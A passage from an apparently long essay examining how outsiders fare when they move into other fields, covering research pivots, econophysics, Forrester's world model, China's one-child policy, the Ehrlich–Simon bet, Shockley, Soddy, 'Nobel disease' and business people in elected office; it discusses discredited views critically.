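COVID research teams had about 1.5 more authors than usual and more often included people who had not worked together before. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, which gives some support to Ballantyne's advice to work with insiders, but they did not remove the penalty for changing fields.

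### What citations can't show

Citation counts are a poor test of whether a paper is correct. In the study's data, 164,988 researchers had cited at least one of the 13,455 retracted papers before a journal withdrew it. A newcomer's paper might be widely cited despite being wrong, or ignored despite being correct.

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) includes an anonymous review of the earlier version, written for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. The evaluator praised the data but thought the study had underexplored the benefits of pivoting, and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journal editors want might explain some of the pattern. The evaluator also questioned measuring pivots by journal rather than by field. Hill and colleagues do report a version based on fields, and the penalty is still there. It is also similar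 whether they count citations over two, five or ten years. Neither check can detect a benefit to other people, such as a method that a physicist brings to biology and that biologists soon use without citing him.

A physicist's paper on wages also differs from his remarks on the radio because he has worked on the paper for months, perhaps with an economist, and referees have read it. One might expect the remarks to be worse, but this study can't show by how much. Most pivots in the data are also smaller than a move from turbulence to labour markets.

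The disadvantage of changing fields may shrink with time. Dashun Wang, who helped lead the study, told Physics World that researchers face it "at least initially", and suggested that institutions pair newcomers with established scholars in the new field. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) found that highly productive scientists switched topics less than others in their first twelve years but more later. Experience may make switching easier, or it may only be that productive people with secure jobs are able to take the risk.

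Formal retraining seems to help. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university. More than a third of applicants wanted to study a different subject from that of their last degree. An average-sized change of subject was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, and those who enrolled took longer to graduate. Their early publications and citations were about as good as those of other students, but showed no sign of the advantage that some advocates of interdisciplinary work expect outsiders to have. These results suggest that people who enter a field by studying it can catch up in a few years. They don't show that anyone can retrain, because admissions committees had already rejected the applicants they thought least prepared.

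### Contests that outsiders win

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock.

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) tell this story in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, then study a modern equivalent, 166 problems that 26 firms posted on InnoCentive. The firms' own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, so a solver's reputation could not affect the decision.

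Jeppesen and Lakhani then asked entrants how far each problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point of distance raised the odds of winning by an estimated 3.3%. This small effect could fairly easily have arisen by chance, and it was weaker still when they left out people who had worked in teams. Women also won more often than men. Among survey respondents, 7 of 32 women had won, compared with 32 of 288 men. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute the difference to women's exclusion from the centre of their professions, which may have given them a different view of the problems. They also suggest that women enter only when they are more certain of their answer.

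The modest advantage of distance still seems to contradict the pivot penalty. Part of the explanation is that a firm running a contest uses only the best answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist has a 3% chance of solving a problem and an outsider has a 1% chance. If the firm could hire only one person, it should choose the specialist. But ten specialists would have a 26% chance of producing at least one solution (1 − 0.97¹⁰), while 200 outsiders would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The firm loses very little from the failed attempts, whereas every published failure lowers the average in Hill's data.

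The number of distant entrants can't fully explain their success, because in Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey they also did slightly better individually. The choice of problems probably matters too. The firm's chemists had already tried what chemists usually try, so another chemist was likely to repeat their failures. A physicist solved one chemical engineering problem by applying principles of electromagnetism. Nearly three-quarters of winners based their entry at least partly on a solution that they or somebody else had already developed, so many of them already knew of something close to the answer even though the problem was outside their field.

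People also chose which problems to attempt, so a biologist with nothing to offer on a problem could skip it. On average, about 240 people read a problem in detail and ten submitted a solution. Those who entered tended to be highly trained, since 65% of the survey's respondents had doctorates, and winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on their entry.

All this depends on whether the firm can recognise a solution, as a chemist can when the firm wants something to stabilise an enzyme at high pH. A government that asked the public how to raise low wages would have no comparable way to identify the good idea. A television producer who invites a famous physicist to discuss wages gets only one outsider's answer, and outsiders look worst in that situation.

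### Physicists in economics

Physicists have long tried to apply their methods to economies. *Econophysics Through Computation* (2020) traces the idea to a 1931 textbook on heat, in which Meghnad Saha and B. N. Srivastava suggested that statistical physics might explain how income and wealth are distributed. The physicist H. Eugene Stanley coined the word "econophysics" at a conference in Kolkata in 1995.

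In 2006 four economists, Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, published a critique called "Worrying Trends in Econophysics". They were not defending orthodoxy, and Keen and Ormerod had both written books attacking mainstream economics. The physicist Joseph McCauley quotes their four charges in his reply:

- econophysicists don't know the work that economists have already done
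- they resist more rigorous statistical methods
- they believe that universal regularities exist in many areas of economic life
- they use unsuitable theoretical models, mostly ones in which something like energy is conserved

A simple model shows why assuming that money is conserved can be a problem. Two traders with $60 and $40 pool their money and divide the $100 at random, and then each does the same with somebody else. After thousands of meetings, most traders have less than the average and a few have several times as much, even if they all started with the same amount. The same mathematics describes how molecules in a gas share energy when they collide. But banks create money when they lend, and workers and firms produce things, so the total in a real economy isn't fixed. A model without production is of little use for working out how a tax would affect a real economy.

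The charge about statistics is that a physicist used to finding power laws may be too quick to see one. If stock market losses follow a power law, doubling the size of a loss makes it rarer by the same factor, however large the loss already is. This gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Other distributions can look almost straight over a limited range, but they imply far fewer extreme crashes.

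In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, McCauley concedes more than his tone suggests. He agrees that money isn't conserved, though he says the main research groups don't assume it is and standard economic theory makes the same mistake. He also agrees that physicists often expect numbers to be universal without evidence. For example, the number that describes how quickly large price changes become rare ranges from about 2 to 7 across financial markets. He thinks careful analysts already avoid the error about power laws, and he criticises some fellow econophysicists for models with so many adjustable parts that no data could refute them.

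McCauley concedes nothing on the first charge. He writes that econophysicists are "safer to ignore the lessons taught in standard economics texts" than to take them seriously, because the data have refuted the theory in those texts. He means the theory in which well-informed people make the best possible choices and prices balance supply and demand everywhere at once. McCauley had read a good deal of economics, so this isn't the casual contempt that Ballantyne describes. But his argument applies to less of economics than he thinks. For example, the comparison of homes in the San Francisco rent study would hold even if that theory were false. A physicist who skipped such work because of what he had heard about the textbooks would miss the evidence it offers.

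McCauley is more cautious about what physicists can do. His group had avoided economic data from outside finance because the data were so sparse that many unrelated models would fit them. Financial markets, by contrast, produce new prices every second. If he is right, physicists' skills are most useful in finance, where data are almost as plentiful as in a laboratory, and least useful on questions such as the minimum wage.

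McCauley also predicted that standard economic theory would "eventually disappear" and that econophysics would replace it. He proposed that economics students drop courses in microeconomics and macroeconomics to make time for subjects such as statistical physics and cell biology. Twenty years later, universities still teach both courses, though McCauley set no date, so the prediction hasn't strictly failed. In *Econophysics*, the economist Chen and the physicist Li (2011) described a "young but quickly growing discipline" that had expanded into the study of economic growth, business cycles and economic networks. Econophysics has survived alongside economics, mainly as a speciality of physicists, who publish much of it in physics journals.

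### Tinbergen and Kahneman

Jan Tinbergen moved into economics from physics and Daniel Kahneman from psychology, and both won the Nobel prize in economics. Nobody keeps a list of the physicists and psychologists who tried the same and failed, so Tinbergen's and Kahneman's success is weak evidence of the odds, and how they succeeded is more informative.

Tinbergen studied physics at Leiden under Paul Ehrenfest, who encouraged his interest in economics. His 1929 thesis was about minimum problems in both subjects, which involve finding the arrangement that makes some quantity, such as energy in physics or cost in economics, as small as possible. He then spent years at the Dutch statistical office working on figures for prices, wages and trade. In 1936 he built a model of the Dutch economy with about two dozen equations and used it to compare ways of reducing unemployment, including devaluation.

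The economist John Maynard Keynes attacked Tinbergen's statistical methods in 1939. He doubted that anyone could list all the causes of a boom or slump, or that their effects would stay the same from one decade to the next. Tinbergen replied in the same journal, and economists have argued about both objections ever since. Tinbergen had once studied physics, but by the time he shared the first Nobel prize in economics, in 1969, he had been working on economies for forty years.

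Kahneman remained a psychologist. He and Amos Tversky, also a psychologist, studied how people choose between gambles, a question in their own field that economists also needed to answer. They found that people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. They published their theory in 1979 in *Econometrica*, an economics journal, where the people best placed to find fault with it would read it.

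When Kahneman began studying markets, he worked with two economists, Richard Thaler and Jack Knetsch. In the 1980s they asked members of the public about a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. They found that 82% of respondents called the increase unfair, although in a textbook market it ensures that the shovels go to the people who want them most. A psychologist could have run the survey alone, but the economists knew which answers would surprise their colleagues. If customers punish shops they consider unfair, a shop may keep its price at $15 and run out of shovels.

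## Case histories of scientists on economics and society

Jan Tinbergen had worked with Dutch economic statistics for years before he modelled the country's economy. The engineer Jay Forrester sketched a model of the world's economy and environment on a flight home from a meeting in 1970 and had a working version within weeks.

### Forrester's model of the world

*Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, 2012) describes Forrester's path from engineering to management. He came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1939 to study electrical engineering, worked on automatic control, and later invented the magnetic memory that dominated computing for twenty years. In 1956 he moved to MIT's management school. There he explained that firms hire and lay off workers in waves because managers respond too late or too strongly when sales change, and so overshoot. He called his method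 system dynamics.

Forrester then applied his modelling method to cities, working with a former mayor of Boston. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he says he had not worked on urban policy before. His model implied that poor districts have too much cheap housing, because it attracts more poor people than the district has jobs for. He concluded that four common remedies, including job training and low-cost housing, ranged from useless to harmful.

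Forrester expected critics to ask for data. He answered that "the problem is not shortage of data", because people already know roughly how the parts of a society work but not what happens when the parts interact, which a computer can work out. He also argued, reasonably, that everyone who supports a law has some model of society in mind, and that a model written as equations is easier to criticise than one in a politician's head.

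A system dynamics model resembles a set of tanks joined by pipes. The level in each tank next year is this year's level plus what flows in, minus what flows out. Births flow into the population tank and deaths flow out, at rates that depend on the levels of food, crowding, pollution and wealth. The computer repeats this calculation step by step through a simulated century or two. Forrester published his world model in 1971. The next year a team that included his former student Dennis Meadows published a larger version in *The Limits to Growth*, for a group called the Club of Rome. The book sold 10 million copies. In the larger model's standard run, resources run out by the middle of the twenty-first century, and industry, food and population collapse.

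The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's book in *World dynamics: measurement without data* (1973). In a passage that MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020) quotes, he accused Forrester of lacking humility for predicting that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990. Nordhaus set out his main objections more plainly in an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974). Forrester assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, whereas almost every study had found the opposite. He left out technical progress, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. He also left out prices. When a resource runs short in his model, nobody pays more for it, so nobody recycles it or looks for a substitute.

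Forrester had a good answer to Nordhaus's criticism about population. As the chemist Ugo Bardi explains in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), Nordhaus had taken one equation, held food, crowding and pollution constant, and compared the result with real countries, where all three vary. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as incomes rose, roughly as they do in the data. Bardi adds that Isaac Newton also thought of his law of gravity before checking it against the planets. But Newton's law has one adjustable constant, whereas Hayes counted more than 400 numbers in the *Limits* model that had to come from knowledge of the real world. A model with that many can match a few rising curves and still make wrong predictions.

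Forrester had no comparable answer about prices and technology, which strongly affect the result. According to Nordhaus, the model contained enough natural resources for 400 years at the current rate of use. It is simple to calculate how long that stock would last if use changed by a fixed percentage each year.

| Yearly change in resource use | A 400-year stock lasts | An 800-year stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
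| None | 400 years | 800 years |
| 3% growth | 87 years | 109 years |
| 1% growth | 162 years | 221 years |
| 0.5% decline | For ever | For ever |

The second row shows why talk of undiscovered oil didn't impress Forrester's supporters. If use grows by 3% a year, doubling the stock adds only 22 years. The last row shows Nordhaus's case, in which an economy can grow by 3% a year while using less of a resource, if the amount it needs per unit of output falls by about 3.5% a year. All future use then adds up to only 200 years of use at today's rate. Rising prices encourage firms to reduce the amount they need, but not necessarily by enough.

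World output per person has risen by more than half since 1990, so living standards did not peak that year. Meadows and two colleagues published a sequel in 1992. In its basic scenario, food production per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40% over the next three decades, but it actually rose. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) noted that the sequel recommended an industrial output of $350 per person a year and called this South Korea's level, when South Korea's income per person was about $7,190. Meadows replied that the figure meant consumer goods at 1968 prices. Nordhaus calculated that this was still only about an eleventh of average income in rich countries.

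Lane (2019), in *New Truths Begin as Heresies*, defends the models by arguing that they were never forecasts, only a way to explore policies. But *The Limits to Growth* called a sudden decline "the most probable result" if trends continued unchanged. Hayes mentions a study by Graham Turner that found the model closely matched data for 1970 to 2000. The collapse in the standard run comes later, however, so those decades could not test it. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique for the RAND Corporation, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated their case for the model.

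The best defence of Forrester is that he took global pollution seriously when few economists did. Nordhaus had said in 1974 that prices can't protect air and water, because nobody owns them. By 1992 he thought it would be "reckless" to dismiss ecological worries out of hand, and that waste was more likely to limit growth than a shortage of minerals. He also built a model of the climate and the economy that runs far into the future. Bardi considers this the same fault that Nordhaus had found in Forrester.

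### Song Jian and the one-child policy

Forrester's model had little direct effect on any government, but a related style of modelling may have had a large effect in China. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes the case in *Just One Child* (2008). Song Jian was a Soviet-trained control engineer who worked on China's missiles and had no training in demography. At a congress in Helsinki in 1978, he learned that European scientists were applying control theory to population, partly in response to *The Limits to Growth*. Within two years, he and a few colleagues had projected China's population for the next hundred years.

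Their central equation describes p, the number of people of age a at time t:

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂a = −μp

In the model, everyone ages by a year each year, and a proportion μ of each age group dies. Newborns enter at age zero. Their number is β, the average number of children per woman, times the total number of women across all ages, weighted by how likely women are to give birth at each age. A control engineer may see β as a control and ask which value will bring the population to a chosen size by a chosen date.

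Small differences in β, the average number of children per woman, can lead to large differences in population over a century. Suppose 100 women and their female descendants have one child each, 48.6% of babies are girls, and no girl dies young. The women will have 49 daughters, 24 granddaughters and 11 great-granddaughters. If every woman has three children instead, there will be 310 great-granddaughters. Song's team calculated that China would have about 4.3 billion people in 2080 if women kept having three children each, and about 370 million if they soon had only one.

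This arithmetic was sound, and demographers had used similar methods for decades. But the equation left out people's reasons for having children, a factor with no equivalent in guiding a missile. Chinese peasants relied on sons to work the land and support them in old age, so many would resist a limit of one, hide births or try to make sure the one child was a boy. The equation could be used to project the number of old people per worker, but not to judge what life would be like for an old person in a village with no pension, whose only child was a married daughter living elsewhere.

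Some people raised these objections. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a Party school in Shanxi province, told a conference in 1979 that a one-child rule would be cruel to peasants and would age the population quickly. He proposed allowing two children per couple, born late and spaced well apart. Greenhalgh argues that he and others lost the argument partly because Song had computers, equations and the prestige of missile science. There were also few trained demographers left to check the engineers' work, because the government had abolished sociology as a university subject in 1952 and silenced China's best-known advocate of birth control a few years later.

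In September 1980 the Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. The rules that followed led to forced abortions and sterilisations. By 2010, about 118 boys were born in China for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. From 1985 the government let Liang try his own plan in Yicheng county, where couples could have two children. The county's population grew more slowly than the country's. One volunteer county isn't strong evidence about a billion people, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a one-child rule could work.

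Historians disagree about how much Song influenced the one-child policy. In 1979, before he published his projections, several provinces were already rewarding couples who stopped at one child, and a vice-premier had called for one-child families. Song may therefore have justified a decision that China's leaders were already making. Greenhalgh answers that the earlier slogan was "one is best, two at most", and that the projections helped to turn a preference for one child into a rule for nearly everyone.

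Scholars also dispute how much the policy reduced fertility. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong, in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), argue that as much as three-quarters of the fall in Chinese fertility since 1970 happened before the policy began. The average number of children per woman had fallen from nearly six to under three during the 1970s, under an earlier and often coercive campaign. They attribute most of the later fall to economic development, and reject the official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births. Thailand's fertility fell about as far without any such rule. If they are right, Song helped to justify a policy that caused great suffering but had a fairly small effect on the size of China's population, and his critics overstate his influence on it.

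Song was wrong to treat a projection as a reason for a policy. The best defence of him is that the government was worried about fast population growth, he answered the question it asked, and his arithmetic was correct.

### Ehrlich, Simon and five metals

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, was more certain than Forrester and far more famous than Song. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

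Specialists were divided, so Ehrlich was not defying a settled expert view. In a book written with his brother, the agronomist William Paddock had predicted great famines by 1975. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheats that raised harvests in Mexico, India and Pakistan, said when he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that the wheats had only given humanity a breathing space. Ehrlich differed from Borlaug mainly in expressing no doubt.

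Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed perhaps a few million people in the 1970s, about a hundredth of the number Ehrlich had predicted. Harvests grew faster than population, and the world's population growth rate peaked at about the time his book came out.

In 1980 Julian Simon, an economist who thought human ingenuity would keep raw materials cheap, publicly offered to bet on the price of any of them. Ehrlich accepted with John Holdren and John Harte, who had both trained in physics. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

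By 1990 the world had over 800 million more people, yet all five metals were cheaper in real terms. The basket's value had fallen from $1,000 to $423.93 in 1980 dollars, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07. Prospectors had found new nickel deposits, a cartel that had kept the price of tin high had collapsed, and manufacturers had replaced some metals with plastic, ceramics and glass fibre. Nordhaus had pointed out that Forrester's model left out these responses to high prices.

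The bet between Ehrlich and Simon is a much weaker test than its fame suggests. The prices of industrial metals rise and fall together with the world economy, so five metals over one decade amount to little more than one observation. Prices were also unusually high in 1980, after the booms of the 1970s. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated that Ehrlich would have won more often than Simon if the two men had made the same bet in other years since 1900. That doesn't show that metals were running out either, because overlapping ten-year periods share most of their years, so one long boom can decide many of the bets.

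Ehrlich had never thought metal prices were a good measure of what worried him. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and tropical forest area. Simon refused, saying he would bet only on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Ehrlich would probably have won on temperature and Simon on life expectancy. Each man wanted to bet on the subject he knew best, and a biologist's warning about forests deserves more weight than his forecast of tin prices.

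Simon is an odd example of an insider. He had a doctorate in business economics and was known for his work on advertising and mail-order selling before he turned to population. But he spent years studying population data before he made the offer.

### Shockley on heredity and social policy

William Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor. He had a doctorate in physics and later taught at Stanford, where he turned to genetics. Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues report in *Nobelists Gone Wild* that he claimed the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans was largely or entirely genetic. He said his research led him "inescapably" to this opinion, and that better living conditions could do little to close the gap. He also believed Black Americans were having children faster than white Americans and so lowering the nation's intelligence. He proposed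 paying people he considered genetically disadvantaged to undergo sterilisation. In one version, the government would pay $1,000 for each IQ point below 100.

Geneticists at the physicist William Shockley's own university, among them the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, publicly condemned his views on heredity and intelligence in the 1960s as a pseudo-scientific excuse for prejudice. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin explained the central error, which the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen had also made. Studies of twins may show that genes account for much of the variation in IQ scores within a group, but they do not show why two groups differ. If a gardener mixes a bag of varied seed, sows one handful in rich soil and another in poor soil, and treats every plant within a plot alike, the differences in height within each plot are entirely genetic, but the difference between the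 two plots' average heights is entirely due to the soil.

A physicist could quickly follow this argument, but would need some knowledge of American society to see how different the environments were. Shockley was writing about people who had grown up under legal segregation.

Later evidence counts against William Shockley's opinion that little could be done about the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans. Average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, which is much too fast for genes to explain. William Dickens and James Flynn estimated in 2006 that Black Americans had closed the gap by four to seven points since 1972. Other psychologists dispute the size of that gain, and no experiment can directly measure the effect of segregation. But Shockley had claimed certainty on a question that the methods of his day could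 not answer.

The strongest points in his defence are that he called for research, that a few psychologists agreed with him, and that individual differences in IQ scores do have a large genetic component. These points do not justify the conclusion about race, let alone the payments. Even a correct theory of heredity would not have established whose children a government should want.

### Soddy on money and debt

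Frederick Soddy won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on radioactive substances and isotopes, forms of an element that differ in atomic weight. By then he had begun to write about economics, and he continued for most of the rest of his life. In *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* (1926), he argued that economists confused wealth with claims on wealth. Coal, wheat and machinery are subject to the laws of physics, so they burn, rot and rust, whereas debts grow by arithmetic alone. A debt of £100 at 5% compound interest becomes about £13,150 in a century, and no farm or factory is sure to grow that fast. Soddy thought that when debts outgrow wealth, society has to wipe out some of them through inflation, bankruptcy or revolt.

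Soddy blamed the banks for much of this. When a bank lends a shopkeeper £1,000, it creates the money by adding £1,000 to her account. The money disappears when she repays the loan. The amount of money in a country therefore grows when bankers feel confident and shrinks in a slump, when people need it most. Soddy wanted banks to hold a pound of government money for every pound in their customers' current accounts, which would stop them from creating money. The government would issue new money instead, using a price index to decide how much. He also wanted Britain to leave the gold standard, which tied the pound to a fixed weight of gold, and to let exchange rates move.

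Most economists who noticed the book thought a good chemist was making a fool of himself. The exception was Frank Knight of the University of Iowa, who reviewed it in 1927 and judged its main practical proposal theoretically correct. Knight soon moved to Chicago and became one of the most influential economists in America.

Much of Soddy's programme has since become ordinary policy. Britain left the gold standard in 1931, most rich countries let their exchange rates float in the 1970s, and their governments publish price indexes that central banks use to set policy. The Bank of England explained in 2014 that banks create money when they lend, and that many textbooks describe this wrongly. Herman Daly and other ecological economists took up Soddy's point that physical limits apply to economies. In 1933 Knight and several colleagues at Chicago urged the US government to require full reserves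 against bank deposits, and the economist Irving Fisher campaigned for the same idea. But no large country has adopted full reserves, and about three-quarters of Swiss voters rejected them in 2018.

Soddy got some things wrong. Debts grow without limit only if nobody pays the interest. A shopkeeper who pays her 5% out of each year's takings still owes £1,000 at the end, and the lender can spend what she pays. In the worst part of the book, Soddy cited the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery that *The Times* had exposed in 1921, as evidence of a financial conspiracy to enslave the world.

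Soddy also didn't cause most of the changes that support his views. John Maynard Keynes attacked Britain's return to gold in 1925, and an 1844 law already required the Bank of England to back most of its notes with gold. Soddy's success may show only that an intelligent man who reads about money for years will reach some of the same conclusions as economists.

Even so, a rule to ignore chemists on the subject of money would have led Soddy's readers in 1926 to reject his banking reform along with the forgery. Those who trusted him because of his Nobel Prize would have accepted both. Knight could separate the good proposal from the rest because he knew the subject. Ballantyne's advice to become less confident is easier to defend than such a rule, since a less confident Soddy could have made the same proposals and might have doubted the conspiracy.

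### Counting the "Nobel disease"

Sceptics think Nobel laureates commonly embrace strange ideas after winning the prize, a habit they call "Nobel disease". *The Nobel Disease* (Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2020) describes eight science laureates who did so and lists eight more. To qualify, an idea had to be held with conviction, highly implausible, rejected by essentially all scientific experts, and based mostly on anecdotes or uncorroborated evidence. The laureates include Shockley, Linus Pauling and Jan Tinbergen's brother Nikolaas, who won a Nobel Prize in 1973 for research on animal behaviour. Nikolaas turned to autism soon afterwards, and went on to recommend that mothers cure it by holding their children for long periods, even if the children resisted.

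Basterfield and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They call their cases existence proofs, meaning evidence that something can happen. One brilliant person with a foolish belief is enough to refute the idea that brilliance protects people from such beliefs. But they say the cases are "of unknown representativeness" and easy to cherry-pick, and that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to such errors than other scientists.

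In Folkvett's *Nobelprissjukan* (2020), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a rough count of sixteen cases among just over 600 science laureates. He considers this rate, 2.7%, low given how widespread such ideas are in society. But the count includes only cases that four psychologists had listed, and the total depends on how hard anyone looks. In their book chapter, Lilienfeld and colleagues name five more, including Pierre Curie, who attended seances, and the physicist J. J. Thomson, who belonged to the Society for Psychical Research for 34 years. That makes 21, or about 3.5%. A historian could probably find others, but might also exclude Thomson, since joining a society that investigates ghosts is not the same as believing in them.

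Most of these cases have little to do with economics or government. Of the 21 laureates, only five are on the list for their views on race or eugenics, and the rest are there mainly for beliefs about medicine, physics, evolution, climate or the paranormal. Several stayed within their own field. Luc Montagnier, who shared a prize for discovering HIV, claimed that the DNA of viruses and bacteria gives off electromagnetic waves in water. Louis Ignarro won his prize for research on nitric oxide, then promoted a supplement that was supposed to raise the body's level of it. He earned millions from the company that sold the supplement, which is a simpler explanation for his promoting it than misplaced expertise.

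Lilienfeld and colleagues suggest several reasons why brilliant people might be at risk of adopting strange beliefs. Openness to new ideas helps scientists make discoveries but may also make them receptive to bad ideas. Clever people may be better at inventing arguments for what they already want to believe, and admirers may stop contradicting them. These hypotheses are reasonable, but these cases are not enough to test them, because each trait probably also describes many laureates who never said anything strange. The psychologists also know of no systematic evidence that laureates are more narcissistic than other scientists.

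Nobody has counted the laureates who kept quiet about society or were right about it. A fair study would need to include them, along with scientists of similar ability who never won. The Nobel archives could supply the second group, because they release the names of unsuccessful nominees after fifty years. Researchers could collect what both groups published about society, remove the names and ask specialists to rate it. They would have to decide which period's standards to apply, as well as which field the specialists should come from, because most economists in 1926 would have dismissed Soddy's book as foolish, while an economist today might accept part of it and reject the rest.

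## Entrepreneurs in government and social policy

Business people run for office by the thousand, and election records include the losers, whereas nobody has a full list of the Nobel laureates who gave advice about society. *Business as usual* (Beach and Jones, 2016) cites a Gallup poll in which 81% of Americans thought someone with business or management experience would improve how the country is governed. *Business owners and executives as politicians* (Kirkland, 2021) reports that nearly 32% of mayors in a sample of 263 US cities had owned or run a business, more than had come from any other occupation.

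### Candidates who barely won

Researchers concentrate on very close races between a business candidate and another candidate, because a city that elects a business owner by a landslide may already be richer than its neighbours or closer to bankruptcy. A city where a restaurant owner gets 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one where a restaurant owner gets 49.5%, so chance largely decides which city gets a business mayor.

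The researchers plot each city's later spending against the business candidate's margin. They fit one line to the cities where that candidate lost and another to the cities where that candidate won, then measure the gap between the lines at a margin of zero. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The gap includes the effect of anything that often accompanies a business career, such as wealth or conservative opinions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of what the winner learned in business. The other candidate is often no expert on cities either. In Kirkland's data, lawyers were the next largest group.

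*America's Mayors* (2017), an earlier version of Kirkland's study, describes business candidates ranging from the head of a department-store chain to the owners of funeral homes and a cheese factory. The table gives some of her estimates, which compare spending, in 2000 dollars, two years after roughly 140 of the closest elections.

| Yearly city spending per resident | Estimated effect of a business mayor | 95% range |
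|---|---|---|
| Housing and community development | −$27 | −$50 to −$4 |
| Roads | +$90 | +$5 to +$175 |
| Parks and recreation | +$54 | −$6 to +$114 |
| All spending | +$103 | −$207 to +$412 |

The cut in housing and community development spending, much of which helps poorer residents, is about half of what these cities spent on it on average. Total spending shows no sign of the efficiency that business candidates promise, though the estimate is uncertain enough that a cut of a tenth is possible. Kirkland tested ten categories of spending, so one of the two clear results could be due to chance.

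The result for roads is easier to believe because it also appears in Russia. *Private Sector Policymaking* (Szakonyi 2018) used data on more than 33,000 mayors and legislators and over a million government contracts. Business people in office spent more on roads and transport, but didn't change health and education spending or reduce deficits. They also chose contractors less competitively, particularly in construction, though one would hope for the opposite from people used to watching costs.

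Business politicians who serve the public badly may understand government very well. Self-interest may explain their conduct better than ignorance. Szakonyi (2018), in *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, found that when a Russian firm's director won a seat in a regional or local legislature, the firm's revenue rose by 60% over the term. *Executives in Politics* reports that American firms and industries also gain when their executives win federal office.

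Beach and Jones studied California's city councils, where ballots list candidates' occupations instead of their parties. Electing a business person made no detectable difference to spending, revenue, debt, unemployment or the chance of a budget surplus. They estimated that it reduced spending by about 2%, give or take 10 percentage points, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Business people also had little chance to use their management skills, because they usually held one of five seats and a hired city manager carried out the council's policies.

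In the same state, Ouasbaa, Solé-Ollé and Viladecans-Marsal (2025) studied a narrower group, property developers. *When developers hold office* found that electing a developer to a council raised the number of approved housing units by 68% during that term, after which the effect faded. Developers may know which permissions decide whether a project goes ahead, or they may be looking after their industry. Either way, tenants in a city short of homes might welcome the extra approvals.

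Brazilian mayors run their administrations themselves, so they have more opportunity to use what they know about management. In *How Do Business Owners Run Governments?*, Martinez (2024) found that electing a business owner reduced a municipality's revenue by 7.5% and its spending by 8%. An index of health services and outcomes didn't change, and private employment rose slightly. This looks like efficiency, although some harm from lower health spending might take longer than a mayor's term to appear.

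The lower revenue came from smaller discretionary grants, not a deliberate tax cut. The state and federal governments rejected business mayors' applications 3 percentage points more often, which Martinez thinks was because they lacked political skill. Business mayors also did no better than other mayors at keeping staff, so their experience of managing people doesn't seem to have carried over. *Candidatos empresários se tornam políticos melhores?* (Oliveira, Araujo and Souza, 2025) examined 3,379 Brazilian contests and found no difference in economic growth, school results or vaccination coverage.

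People who have worked in government don't automatically do better in office. Hessami, Häcker and Thomas (2025), in *Public administrators as politicians in office*, studied mayors in the German state of Hesse who had previously worked in local administration. Applying for state investment grants takes a lot of paperwork, which such people should be good at, but on average they won no more money than other mayors. They won more when politically aligned with their councils, probably because the alignment gave them more reason to apply.

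The most favourable evidence comes from US governors. *Do Businessmen Make Good Governors?* (Neumeier, 2018) found that under governors with a business background, annual income growth was 0.5 percentage points higher and unemployment was 0.6 percentage points lower. But it also found that these governors tend to take office when the economy is weak, when some recovery would be likely under anyone. Neumeier tried to account for this by comparing their terms with similar ones under other governors, which works only if his data include whatever made a recovery likely.

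*The Economic Consequences of Businesspeople in Politics* (Potrafke, 2024) reviews this literature and accepts the finding about growth in US states. It also concludes that business politicians favour infrastructure over transfers and public consumption. There is fairly good evidence that they have distinctive priorities and much weaker evidence that they run governments better, but there is little to suggest that they run them worse than the politicians they defeat.

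### Why small schools top the rankings

Philanthropists can try social policies without winning an election. Gates (2009) wrote in *2009 Annual Letter from Bill Gates* that the common sense of the business world has "strong application in the philanthropic world", though he expected to make mistakes by over-applying it. By then, his foundation had given over $2 billion to improve American high schools, partly by making them smaller.

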